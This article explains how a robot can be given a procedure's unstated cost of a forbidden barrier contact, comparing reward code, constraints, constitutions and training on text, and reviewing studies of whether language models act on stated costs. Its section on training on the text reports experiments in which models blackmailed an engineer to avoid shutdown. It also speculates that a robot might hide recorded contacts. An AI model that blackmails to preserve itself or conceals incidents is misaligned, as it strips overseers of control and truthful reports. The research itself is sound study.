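| 13-second | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01% | $13.04 | $53 |

A robot that used the rates from text would take the 13-second path and lose 64 cents on every transfer. The designer could correct the odds by multiplying them by s/r, but few plants know how many uneventful transfers went unmentioned. Rates from text can also be too low, because people don't report brushes they never discover or small delays they don't think are worth writing up.

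Kauf and colleagues also tested what language models learn about events from text. They compared the probabilities that five models, released between 2018 and 2023, assigned to the sentences in 1,215 pairs. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Current models are far more capable, so the test is poor evidence about them. But reporting bias is in the texts themselves, so a model that counted the events in those texts more accurately would still get the wrong rate for how often they happen.

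A language model is therefore more useful for listing the possible causes and consequences of a brush than for estimating its probability.

### A sentence from the procedure

Suppose the sterile line's operating procedure contains this invented sentence:

> In a sterile zone the gripper must not touch the barrier, and the operator must report any contact before releasing the batch.

The sentence supplies information that the sensor log lacks, including an institutional condition, a forbidden event and a duty with a deadline. It doesn't say how serious a violation would be, or why. A procedure can usually leave this out because the people on the line already know that a ruined batch is serious, but a learned objective includes that knowledge only if the designer provides it. Four methods are commonly used to turn the sentence into robot behavior, and each deals with the missing measure of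 seriousness differently.

### Reward code

A language model can translate the sentence into a program that calculates the reward. The engineer gives it the sentence and a list of the simulator's variables, such as elapsed time, zone class and contact. The model might return

reward = −seconds − P × [zone is sterile] × [gripper touches barrier],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The engineer runs the code, trains a policy on it and watches the result.

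In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed early on that a language model can turn instructions into reward code for ordinary tasks. They gave GPT-4 an instruction and a Python-style description of the simulator. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, robots trained on expert-written rewards. Running the code and returning any error messages to the model cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero.

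That check finds code that crashes, but not code that sets the wrong penalty. The program needs a value for P, which the sentence doesn't contain, so the language model has to make one up. If it chooses 1,000, the fast path costs $10.10 on average and the careful path about $12.00, so the robot still takes the fast path, even though the program runs without errors and penalizes the right event.

Xie and colleagues also used human feedback to improve the rewards. In their example, a robot told to open a cabinet may pull on the edge of the door and damage it until someone tells it to use the handle. The people giving feedback saw a video and a learning curve. Neither would show a light contact on the sterile line, so feedback there should come from the simulator's contact record.

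This route is the easiest of the four to inspect. An engineer can run the code on a few invented transfers: a clean one, a brush in a sterile zone, a brush in an ordinary zone, and a brush that nobody reports. The last would expose a gap in the formula above, which has no term for the duty to report. A reviewer can also see P in the code and compare it with the break-even price of about $20,200. But a reviewer who checks only that the code matches the sentence will approve any positive value of P.

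### Extracted constraints

A language model can instead turn the sentence into structured records for a planner or constrained learner to enforce. One record would contain the condition "zone is sterile", the event "gripper touches barrier" and a limit. Another would contain the duty to report and its deadline.

Setting the limit still requires the missing price. Taken literally, "must not" means a limit of zero, which none of the three paths can meet, so the constraint's multiplier would grow without bound in training. A robot that is free to stop could comply by never moving, but this would cost $3,600 an hour in line time.

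The designer therefore has to choose a limit above zero, which implies a price per brush. The earlier limits of one brush per 100,000 transfers and one per 2 million had shadow prices of about $20,200 and $1.1 million per brush. One engineer could defend the first limit as a reasonable version of "must not" and another could defend the second, although the implied prices differ by a factor of more than 50.

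Another option is to convert the rule into a geometric constraint, such as 5 mm of clearance at all times. A planner can check that before the robot moves. But the engineer also made up the 5 mm figure, and it doesn't indicate how often the arm strays from its planned path.

Extraction makes it easy to check for completeness. Someone can find every "must" in the procedure and confirm that it has a record that cites its clause. Software can also search the records for rules that contradict each other.

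Extracting a rule from a document often loses the reason for the rule. Here the extracted rule covers the gripper but not the tray it carries, although a tray that touches the barrier could ruin the batch just as easily. A person who knew the reason would extend the rule to the tray without being told, but the planner has only the record, which omits the reason.

### Rules at decision time

The third route uses the sentence as written. Before each action, the software gives a language model the procedure, the camera image, the zone's class and the proposed action, and prompts it to check whether the action would break a rule. If the answer is yes, the software blocks the action.

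On the sterile line, it is unclear whether "take the fast path" breaks the rule. All three paths break it if it covers any action that could lead to contact, but none do if it covers only actions that will probably lead to contact. Neither reading distinguishes the careful path from the other two, because the paths differ only in their small probabilities of contact.

The best-known tests of this route come from Google DeepMind. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the word "constitution" for a set of rules in plain language that goes at the start of a model's prompt. They generated most of theirs automatically, in these steps:

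1. Take a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks.
2. Have a model that handles both images and text propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Have the first model describe several situations that fit the new image, with good and bad instructions for each, and write rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
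4. Merge the rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.
5. Amend each rule by having a language model invent a case that breaks it, revise the rule to cover that case, and repeat.

The paper illustrates the last step with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots to injure people. Taken literally, the law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amendment requires the robot to minimize harm instead.

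A language model used hospital injury reports on 338,265 emergency cases from 2023 to write test questions, such as whether a man slicing carrots should forget the guard on his slicer. The image-based rules also raised the Gemini model's agreement with human judgments on these questions, from 89.7% without a constitution to 94.7% with a short generated one.

The full benchmark added questions about images and ethical dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on it in two modes. In one, the adversary mode, they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

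| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average with a constitution is 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without one. Most of that gain comes from the adversary mode, and the gain in normal mode is only about four points. Part of the gap also comes from the wording of the test, because without a constitution the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

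Amendment raised the average for the 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, those rules did worse in normal mode than no rules. But ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Amendment also makes the text much longer. The best constitution has about 300,000 characters, so it is slow for a model to process before every action and hard for a person to review. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters reached 82.3%.

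Sermanet and colleagues report a result that favors plant procedures. They suggest that specific rules hold up better in the adversary mode because applying them takes no moral judgment. Their example is a rule against leaving a fenced area, which is similar to a rule against touching a barrier. They also propose extracting rules from industrial robot safety standards, but none of the constitutions they tested used such rules.

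The benchmark has two gaps for institutional costs. First, injury reports cover only bodily harm, so no number of them would produce a rule against a brush that ruins a batch but sends nobody to an emergency room. Second, the reports are subject to reporting bias, because they count injured cooks but not the meals that people prepared safely.

The second gap is that the score counts every wrong answer equally. Suppose a checker on the sterile line were wrong 12.3% of the time about whether the rule applied, which is the error rate of the best constitution in normal mode. Each missed sterile zone would cost $37.60 on average and each false alarm $2. Errors would then cost an average of $4.62 per sterile transfer and 25 cents per ordinary one.

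The model's confidence is more useful than its yes-or-no answer. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues turned the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" into a violation score. Using a knife on a banana scored 0%, and using it on a hand scored 92%. The score is the probability that an action breaks a rule, not a measure of how bad the violation would be. If the score were well calibrated for judging whether a zone is sterile, the plant could send the robot down the careful path whenever the score exceeded about 5%, the threshold derived earlier from the two regrets.

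The model also gives a reason and cites a rule, which helps people review its decisions afterward and find bad rules as well as bad answers. In one demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule to protect fragile items. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision.

### Caution written in prose

A document can call for caution without assigning numerical values to harms. A detailed example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude language models. It generally favors judgment over strict rules, but makes an exception when errors would be so harmful that predictability becomes critical. For a few extreme cases, such as helping with a bioweapons attack, it sets "hard constraints" that no argument can override.

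Following these constraints means giving up some good outcomes. They restrict only what Claude itself does, so Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's bioweapons attack. Askell and colleagues knowingly accept this loss in exchange for predictability and reliability. That is close to preferring lower variance over a higher expected benefit, although the constraints cover only a handful of extreme actions.

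A broader asymmetry applies when Claude has reason to depart from what its operators or users want. It should lean toward the most cautious option, such as voicing its doubts or refusing to continue, and avoid taking drastic steps on its own. Askell and colleagues also treat excessive caution as a real harm, but they leave Claude to judge how to weigh it against the harm of too little caution.

A plant that copied this wording into its procedure would still have to supply that rate. On the sterile line, the most cautious way to move a tray is the 13-second path, but if a brush costs $400,000, that path costs more than it saves. Stopping the line would be even more cautious. The wording would also leave the earlier ambiguity unresolved, because Askell and colleagues reserve hard constraints for actions that Claude knows, or thinks quite likely, to be forbidden. A 1 in 10,000 chance of contact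 is far below that threshold, so the plant would have to weigh costs that the procedure does not contain.

### Training on the text

The fourth route puts the procedure into the model's training data. A language model writes many documents about the sentence, such as a page from a training manual, an inspector's memo and an account of a ruined batch. The robot's model trains on these documents, then on recorded transfers.

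The documents are meant to resolve ambiguities in the recordings. A thousand careful transfers in a sterile zone are consistent with "always move slowly", "move slowly near barriers" and "move slowly when a contact would do serious harm". Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining for the same problem in language models. Before training on examples, it adds a stage of training on documents that explain the intended behavior and the reasons for it.

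In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to include reasons in training examples. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three sets of fictional dilemmas in which it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

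They then tried examples that were much less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on them matched the best results of the direct approach with a 28th as much data, and the model also did better on a broader behavior check. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full process, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

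Training on documents helped even without examples of the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training on documents also taught the constitution's content better than training on the same information written as a conversation.

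For the sterile line, this suggests explaining to the robot why contact matters instead of only showing it careful transfers. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, could come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. A robot trained only on "must not touch", without an explanation, might similarly learn to avoid recorded contacts, which would give it a reason to hide them. That is speculation, and the evidence that explanation helps comes from language models that write text and use software tools, not from robots that move trays.

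Such training may also carry over poorly to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training directly on test-like cases improved test scores but not results on separate audits. A plant should therefore test a trained robot on layouts and zones that appear in neither the documents nor the recordings.

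This route is the hardest to inspect. An engineer can quiz the model on the procedure, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize a text without acting on it. In their experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so a quiz provides some evidence, but not enough by itself. Reading the model's explanations is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a robot's model could cite the right clause while something else determined its choice.

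Here too, the stated cost may not affect the robot's choices, even if the documents mention $400,000 on every page. No line of code or table entry holds the figure the robot uses, so the only way to check is to vary the stated cost and see whether the robot's choices change.

### Writing the price beside the rule

The simplest remedy is to add the missing information to the sentence before using any of the four routes. Someone who knows the plant can write it as a short record:

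| Field | Entry for the barrier rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | The plant's current record classes the zone as sterile |
| Event | The gripper, or anything it carries, touches the barrier |
| Reason | Staff can no longer show that the batch is sterile |
| Price | $400,000 on average, from $50,000 to $1.4 million per incident |
| Brush rate | From the simulator and quality records, not from text |
| Duty | Report before release, with a separate penalty for failing to report |
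| Owner and source | The person who approved the price, and the contracts and bills behind it |

Engineers can also use the record to find what to revise when a contract changes. Suppose a new contract raises the average price of a brush to $1.2 million, enough to justify the 13-second path. If the rule is in a prompt, an engineer can edit the text, and the new price is available at the next transfer. Reward code needs a new value for P and another round of training. A constraint is easier to overlook, because the old limit still looks reasonable and the robot still meets it. A model trained on documents has to be trained on new ones, and it may still retain the old price.

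Keeping the price in a separate table, as suggested earlier, avoids retraining the model when the price changes, even if the model also learns from documents. Conditions and reasons change less often, so training on text suits them better.

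## Whether models act on the costs they read

A cost stated in a document matters only if a model that reads it chooses differently as a result. To do that, the model has to know that light contact has a cost, estimate its size reasonably well, choose the path that the cost implies, and notice when the document leaves the cost out. A model can do some of these things without the others. It might explain correctly why contact ruins a batch and still take the fast path through a sterile zone, or it might read a procedure that states no cost and choose a path as if it did.

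### Knowing that a cost exists

ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's successor to the benchmark used for the robot constitutions, tests whether models recognize physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built it from hospital injury reports and safety standards for industrial robots (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). In 319 written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely kind of injury 92.3% of the time on average. On videos, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5.

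One part of the benchmark puts a rule in the prompt, such as a 20 kg limit on what the robot may lift. The model must then point to the objects in a picture that it may handle. Some rules concern sterility, such as avoiding objects on the floor. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, each listing the objects and whether they satisfied the rule. That model had the lowest violation rate.

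The commercial models in these tests date from about September 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. *ARC* (2026) reports that the Gemini Robotics 2 release of July 2026 included a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,632 more tasks, some about a single moment and others about longer sequences.

Even a perfect score on ASIMOV-2.0's pictures would not cover the sterile line's problem, because a picture does not show the zone's class.

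### Estimating how large the cost is

*LabRobFail*, the benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, includes questions about how serious each failure is, with four levels to choose from. GPT-5.4 chose the correct level 47% of the time, and none of the seven general-purpose models exceeded 49%. A model trained on the benchmark's data reached 83% in familiar settings but only 46% when both the objects and the scenes were new, close to the 43% of the general-purpose model it started from.

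GPT-5.4 also wrote the labels, with access to the simulator's record of what had gone wrong. Its score of 47% therefore reflects how well it could reach the same judgment without that record. The task was difficult partly because GPT-5.4 often misjudged whether anything had gone wrong, getting this right only 52% of the time. The score is also consistent with the earlier point that an image often lacks the facts that determine a cost.

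A model's choices imply how heavily it weighs one kind of error against another, even when nobody tells it how to weigh them. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They first asked a model for the probability that a patient needed such care and then, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency department. The probability at which the answers switched from no to yes showed how heavily the model weighed a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary visit.

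These implied ratios varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. An unsuitable default ratio may explain much of ChatGPT Health's poor record in an earlier test by other researchers, where it caught only 48% of clear emergencies. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, which the product reportedly used, was good at ranking patients by urgency. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as costly as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They could not reproduce the product because its prompt and safeguards are not public.

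A default can be wrong on the sterile line too. Missing a sterile zone costs $37.60 on average and a needless careful transfer costs $2, a ratio of about 19 to 1. A model that behaves as if the ratio were 5 to 1 takes the careful path only when the chance that the zone is sterile exceeds 17%, instead of the correct 5%. After the high airflow reading in the earlier example, that chance is 15.5%, so the model takes the fast path and loses an average of $4.15 more than it would on the careful path.

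### Choosing the action that the cost implies

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of this ability. It turned rows from 20 public datasets into short written cases on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, and the model chooses between offering academic support and doing nothing. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is the right choice if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

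The test had two stages:

1. The researchers gave a model the facts of a case without any costs, asked for the probability of the event five times, and averaged the answers.
2. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts along with the costs and a choice of two actions. The model reported a probability again and chose an action.

They used 200 cases and five pairs of costs, ranging from a false alarm costing ten times as much as a missed case to the reverse. They presented each decision in eight framings, including an insurance purchase, a bet and a plain statement of relative costs. They ran each combination twice, which gave 16,000 decision prompts per prompting style.

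The researchers kept the facts of each case fixed, so they could separate two faults. A model might change its probability estimate just because the stakes had changed, or it might choose an action that contradicted the estimate it had just reported.

All six models tested, which were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, had both faults. When the models answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, and larger models did little better. Their probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points once payoffs appeared, even after allowing for random variation between answers. A shift that large could easily move a probability across the sterile line's 5% threshold.

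Prompting the models to reason step by step cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of them. The other three still erred in at least 15% of cases.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that each combined the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. This trained the models to act consistently with their probabilities rather than to predict better. One version of each model learned to give a short answer, and another learned to write out the calculation first.

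The short-answer versions contradicted themselves less often than before in every comparison. Five of the six models had error rates in subject areas left out of training that were within three points of their rates in familiar ones. The shifts in probability fell to between 2 and 12 points. Models trained to write out the calculation usually made the most consistent decisions, and three of them misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings.

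The models had more trouble with new payoff structures. In some runs, the researchers left a whole class of framings, such as bets and trades, out of training. The short-answer versions then contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases from that class. Three of the models that wrote out the calculation did worse on new classes than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason step by step.

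A plant that fine-tunes a small model on its own contracts could have the same problem. If every training contract charges for ruined batches, the model may misread one that pays a bonus for clean batches.

### Larger ratios and stronger models

The largest ratio in those experiments was 10 to 1. The sterile line's ratio is about 19 to 1 for judging whether the zone is sterile, but about 200,000 to 1 for judging whether a particular fast transfer will brush the barrier.

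Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested cost ratios up to 19 to 1. They posed equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as the costs of two errors, and as a bet. The cases came from kidney disease screening, a hidden-role game, and forecasts of social science experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested, came closest to the thresholds the instructions implied and hardly changed its behavior between the three versions. Weaker models behaved differently between versions, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was posed as a bet.

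The triage study tested cost ratios of up to 100 to 1 in both directions, on models including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of that range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it when they answered without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. On the sterile line, responding too little to the stated ratio has the same effect as using a default ratio that is too low.

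The triage prompts probably helped, because they listed the cost of each error, told the model it had training in decision analysis, and instructed it to minimize expected cost. A plant's procedure would not normally include such instructions. A model that minimizes expected cost when told to may not do so when the cost is a single line in a long document.

Older open models did much worse. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 768 patient records from a diabetes dataset. Each model classified patients' risk as high or low. The prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, up to 20 to 1 in either direction, in one of three wordings.

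Raising the cost of a missed patient should make a model more likely to answer "high", and raising the cost of a false alarm should make it more likely to answer "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Both were larger models with the original wording, and the same models failed when the researchers rephrased the sentence. In eight of the ten failures, raising either cost mostly moved the answers in the same direction.

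The models' internal activations contained information about the costs, even though most of their decisions did not follow it. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on these activations, and in all four models the probes identified which error the prompt had made more costly. This result is partly trivial, because the prompts use different words for the two cases, but the probes also worked in the layers where the models were forming their answers. The study did not include reasoning models, and linear probes cannot establish what causes a decision.

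None of these studies tested a ratio close to 200,000 to 1. At that ratio, the model would have to tell whether a probability exceeds 1 in 200,000. Smolin and Wilder's analysis treated any reported probability below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000.

A designer can avoid such extreme ratios by leaving the brush rates and the price to ordinary software. The language model then only has to judge whether the zone is sterile, which brings the ratio down to 19 to 1.

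A still safer design has the model report only a probability and the software apply the 5% threshold. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one reported probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. Using software would also remove the risk that the model misapplies the costs. But the triage study found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, even when they ranked patients well. The plant should therefore check the threshold against past cases where staff know the zone's true class.

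### Rates in words and rates in logs

A document can state that 1 fast transfer in 10,000 ends in a brush, while a log shows that rate only through a long list of individual transfers. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) argued in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people may choose very differently in these two situations. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, but to behave as if they gave them too little when they learn from experience.

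Part of the difference may come from sampling. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's objection that people with small samples often see fewer rare events than the true odds imply. For example, an event with a 10% chance is absent from 35% of samples of ten. Someone who ignores the event after such a sample may be judging the evidence correctly. Short logs from the sterile line have the same problem, since 99% of logs covering 100 fast transfers contain no brush.

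Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for a similar gap in 20 language models and compared them with 360 people. They gave the models pairs of gambles, either with stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. They compared the choices with those of an ideal agent that always maximizes the average payoff.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of reasoning models correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 or more. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Their choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described them as gains or losses.

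Replacing the stated odds with a list of outcomes moved all the leading models away from the ideal, moderately for reasoning models and by a large amount for conversational ones. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also showed a large gap. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

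These results provide little evidence about events as rare as a brush. In Ge and colleagues' example gamble, the less likely outcome has a 30% chance.

An earlier paper, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), used a somewhat rarer loss. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose 100 times between a guaranteed zero points and a gamble that paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The models took the gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds, compared with 71% for people. They usually avoided it right after a loss but went back to it within about two rounds. Both models are now old, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on a model to infer a rare cost from recent history.

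For the sterile line, the prompt should therefore give a brush rate already calculated from the full records, rather than include a log excerpt.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

In the October 2026 study, Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models detect when a prompt lacks a cost they need. Half the prompts gave both the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed case. The rest left out one or both. The researchers replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so a model could not detect the gap from the prompt's length. For the student, this sentence stated that the support would take about 45 minutes.

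Each model had to report a probability, identify which costs were missing, if any, and choose an action only if it had both costs. When the models answered directly, they correctly identified whether anything was missing, and what, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so the models must also have mislabeled many complete prompts or failed to give a usable answer. Step-by-step reasoning and a worked example helped the larger models, but none scored above 87%.

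Fine-tuning the models to give short answers raised the score to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the other five. But these models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of complete cases. Models trained only on complete cases made fewer mistakes, so combining the two tasks seems to have made the decision harder.

The researchers therefore split the work between two models. One checked whether a cost was missing and passed complete cases to the other, which made the decision. This combination got both steps right in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models. A plant could use the same arrangement, with the price table as an additional check, because ordinary software can detect when the table has no entry for a brush in this zone.

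### A test protocol

A plant can adapt these methods to its own robot. The four tests below use the sterile line. Each case should run in a separate conversation so that earlier answers do not affect later ones.

In a paired test, the model gets the same image and instruction twice, but the paperwork classes the zone as sterile in one case and ordinary in the other. The pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the careful path for the sterile zone and the fast path for the ordinary one. A model that always takes the careful path gets half the individual cases right but none of the pairs. The test should also include control pairs in which the paperwork differs only in an irrelevant detail, such as the shift supervisor's name, and the model's choice should stay the same.

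To test whether a model acts on the stated cost, we can tell it the brush rates of all three paths and vary the price of a brush from $1,000 to $10 million, keeping everything else fixed. The model's choices should change with the price.

| Stated price of a brush | Right path |
|---|---|
| Below about $20,200 | Fast |
| Between about $20,200 and $1.1 million | Careful |
| Above about $1.1 million | 13-second |

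The price at which a model switches its choice shows how much weight it gives to the stated cost. A model that switches from the fast path to the careful one at $200,000 treats each stated dollar as worth about 10 cents. It would still choose correctly at $400,000, but would choose wrongly if a new contract reduced the price to $100,000.

The next test doubles the price of line time, which should move the switch between the fast and careful paths to about $40,400. If the model instead becomes more careful, it may be reacting to larger numbers regardless of what they apply to, as most of the models in the diabetes study did.

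One test should withhold a single cost. About half the cases should be complete, and in the rest an irrelevant sentence of the same length should replace either the price of a brush or the price of line time. The model should identify exactly what is missing. Some cases should include a partial figure that is enough to make the choice. For example, if the document states only that a brush costs at least $50,000, the careful path is better than the fast one whatever the exact price, so the model can choose between them without asking.

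A count of needless caution records each time the model takes a slower path than the costs justify, stops the line without a reason, or asks for a price that is already in the document. Without this count, a model could score well on safety by treating every zone as sterile. The table shows the average loss per transfer from two fixed policies, compared with making the right choice in each zone.

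| Policy | Loss if 2% of transfers are sterile | Loss if 50% are sterile |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | $0.75 | $18.80 |
| Always careful | $1.96 | $1.00 |

When sterile transfers are rare, always being cautious has a higher total cost than always being fast. The plant should therefore weight the results by its actual mix of zones and the cost of each mistake, instead of reporting a single accuracy figure.

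Each case needs several runs with different wordings and option orders, because the studies above found that both can change a model's choice. Rewordings of the same case do not count as separate independent cases. If the model makes no mistakes in 300 independent sterile cases, the rule of three puts its error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Errors at that rate would cost at most 38 cents per sterile transfer.

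The studies of cost ratios scored written answers, not robot movements. A vision-language-action model could answer every question about the zone correctly and still take the fast path, because its movements also depend on the recordings it trained on. The plant should therefore repeat the tests with the complete system in a simulator and score the gripper's path.

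## What to do when a cost is unknown

Some costs will still be missing after the designer has audited the objective, assigned values to the consequences and read the documents. The robot then has to act on what it knows, look for more information or ask someone. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that doubt that is acceptable before a reversible action can be unacceptable before an irreversible one. It also warns that asking whenever confidence drops defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. The robot therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

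### The value of a question

Suppose the robot does not know whether a zone is sterile, and let p be the probability that it is. Without an answer, the robot takes whichever path has the lower expected regret. A correct answer removes that regret, so its value per transfer is

min{ (1 − p) × $2, p × $37.60 }.

Suppose a question costs $30, because the line stands still for half a minute while a supervisor checks.

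| Chance that the zone is sterile | Path without an answer | Value of the answer per transfer | Transfers needed to repay $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Fast | $0.04 | 798 |
| 2% | Fast | $0.75 | 40 |
| About 5% | Either | $1.90 | 16 |
| 15.5% | Careful | $1.69 | 18 |
| 50% | Careful | $1.00 | 30 |
| 99% | Careful | $0.02 | 1,500 |

The answer is worth most at about 5%, where the two paths are equally good. At 50% the robot is least certain about the zone, but the answer is worth only about half as much, because the robot loses little by taking the careful path unnecessarily. The value falls toward zero as the robot becomes more certain either way.

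The table assumes that the supervisor is always right. If the supervisor is right nine times in ten, the answer is worth $1.52 when the initial chance that the zone is sterile is 5%, and nothing when it is 50%. At 50%, hearing "ordinary" would still leave a 10% chance that the zone is sterile. That is above the threshold, so the robot would take the careful path whatever the supervisor said.

The robot can often keep working while it waits. Taking the careful path wastes at most $2 per transfer, while stopping the line loses $12 in the same time.

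A question about a price usually needs to be asked only once, so it can be worth asking even when the answer matters little to each transfer. Suppose that under a new contract, the price of a brush is equally likely to be $400,000 or $1.2 million. The careful path is better at the lower price, and the 13-second path is better by 8 cents at the higher one. Knowing the price is therefore worth an average of 4 cents a transfer, or $80,000 a year at 2 million transfers.

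This calculation depends on the robot's own probability estimates. If it estimates a 0.1% chance of a sterile zone when the true chance is 2%, it values the answer at 4 cents instead of 75 and asks too rarely. A cost that nobody has thought of has an implied probability of zero, so under this formula the robot never asks about it.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design gives the robot a reason to be careful about costs that nobody listed. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The robot does not take the written reward literally. It treats it as evidence about the true reward, given the situations that the designer had in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

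P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

The middle term is based on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the situations they considered. The better the resulting behavior scores under a candidate true reward, the more likely a designer with that true reward is to have written the written reward. The method makes this likelihood proportional to exp(β × true return), where β measures how reliable the designer is.

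In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later meets lava, which the designer had not considered. The following numbers are invented for illustration. On the designer's map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt or two of grass. The designer sets a cost of 1 per dirt square and 3 per grass square, so the robot takes the dirt path. The reward has no term for lava, so its cost is zero.

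Suppose the true cost of grass is either 3 or 1, and both are equally likely at first. If it is 3, the dirt path has a true return of −4 and the grass path −6. With β at 1, a designer choosing between a reward that favors dirt and one that favors grass would pick the one that favors dirt with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 88%. If the true cost is 1, the returns are −4 and −2, and that probability is 12%. The written reward favors dirt, so it raises the probability that the true cost is 3 from 50% to 88%.

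The same reward leaves the robot's probabilities for the cost of lava unchanged, because that cost does not affect any return on the designer's map. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to costs of 0, 1 and 100 per lava square. It must now choose between a direct route with two dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour of six dirt squares.

| Route | Written cost | True cost if lava costs 0 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 100 |
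|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 2 | 4 | 202 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

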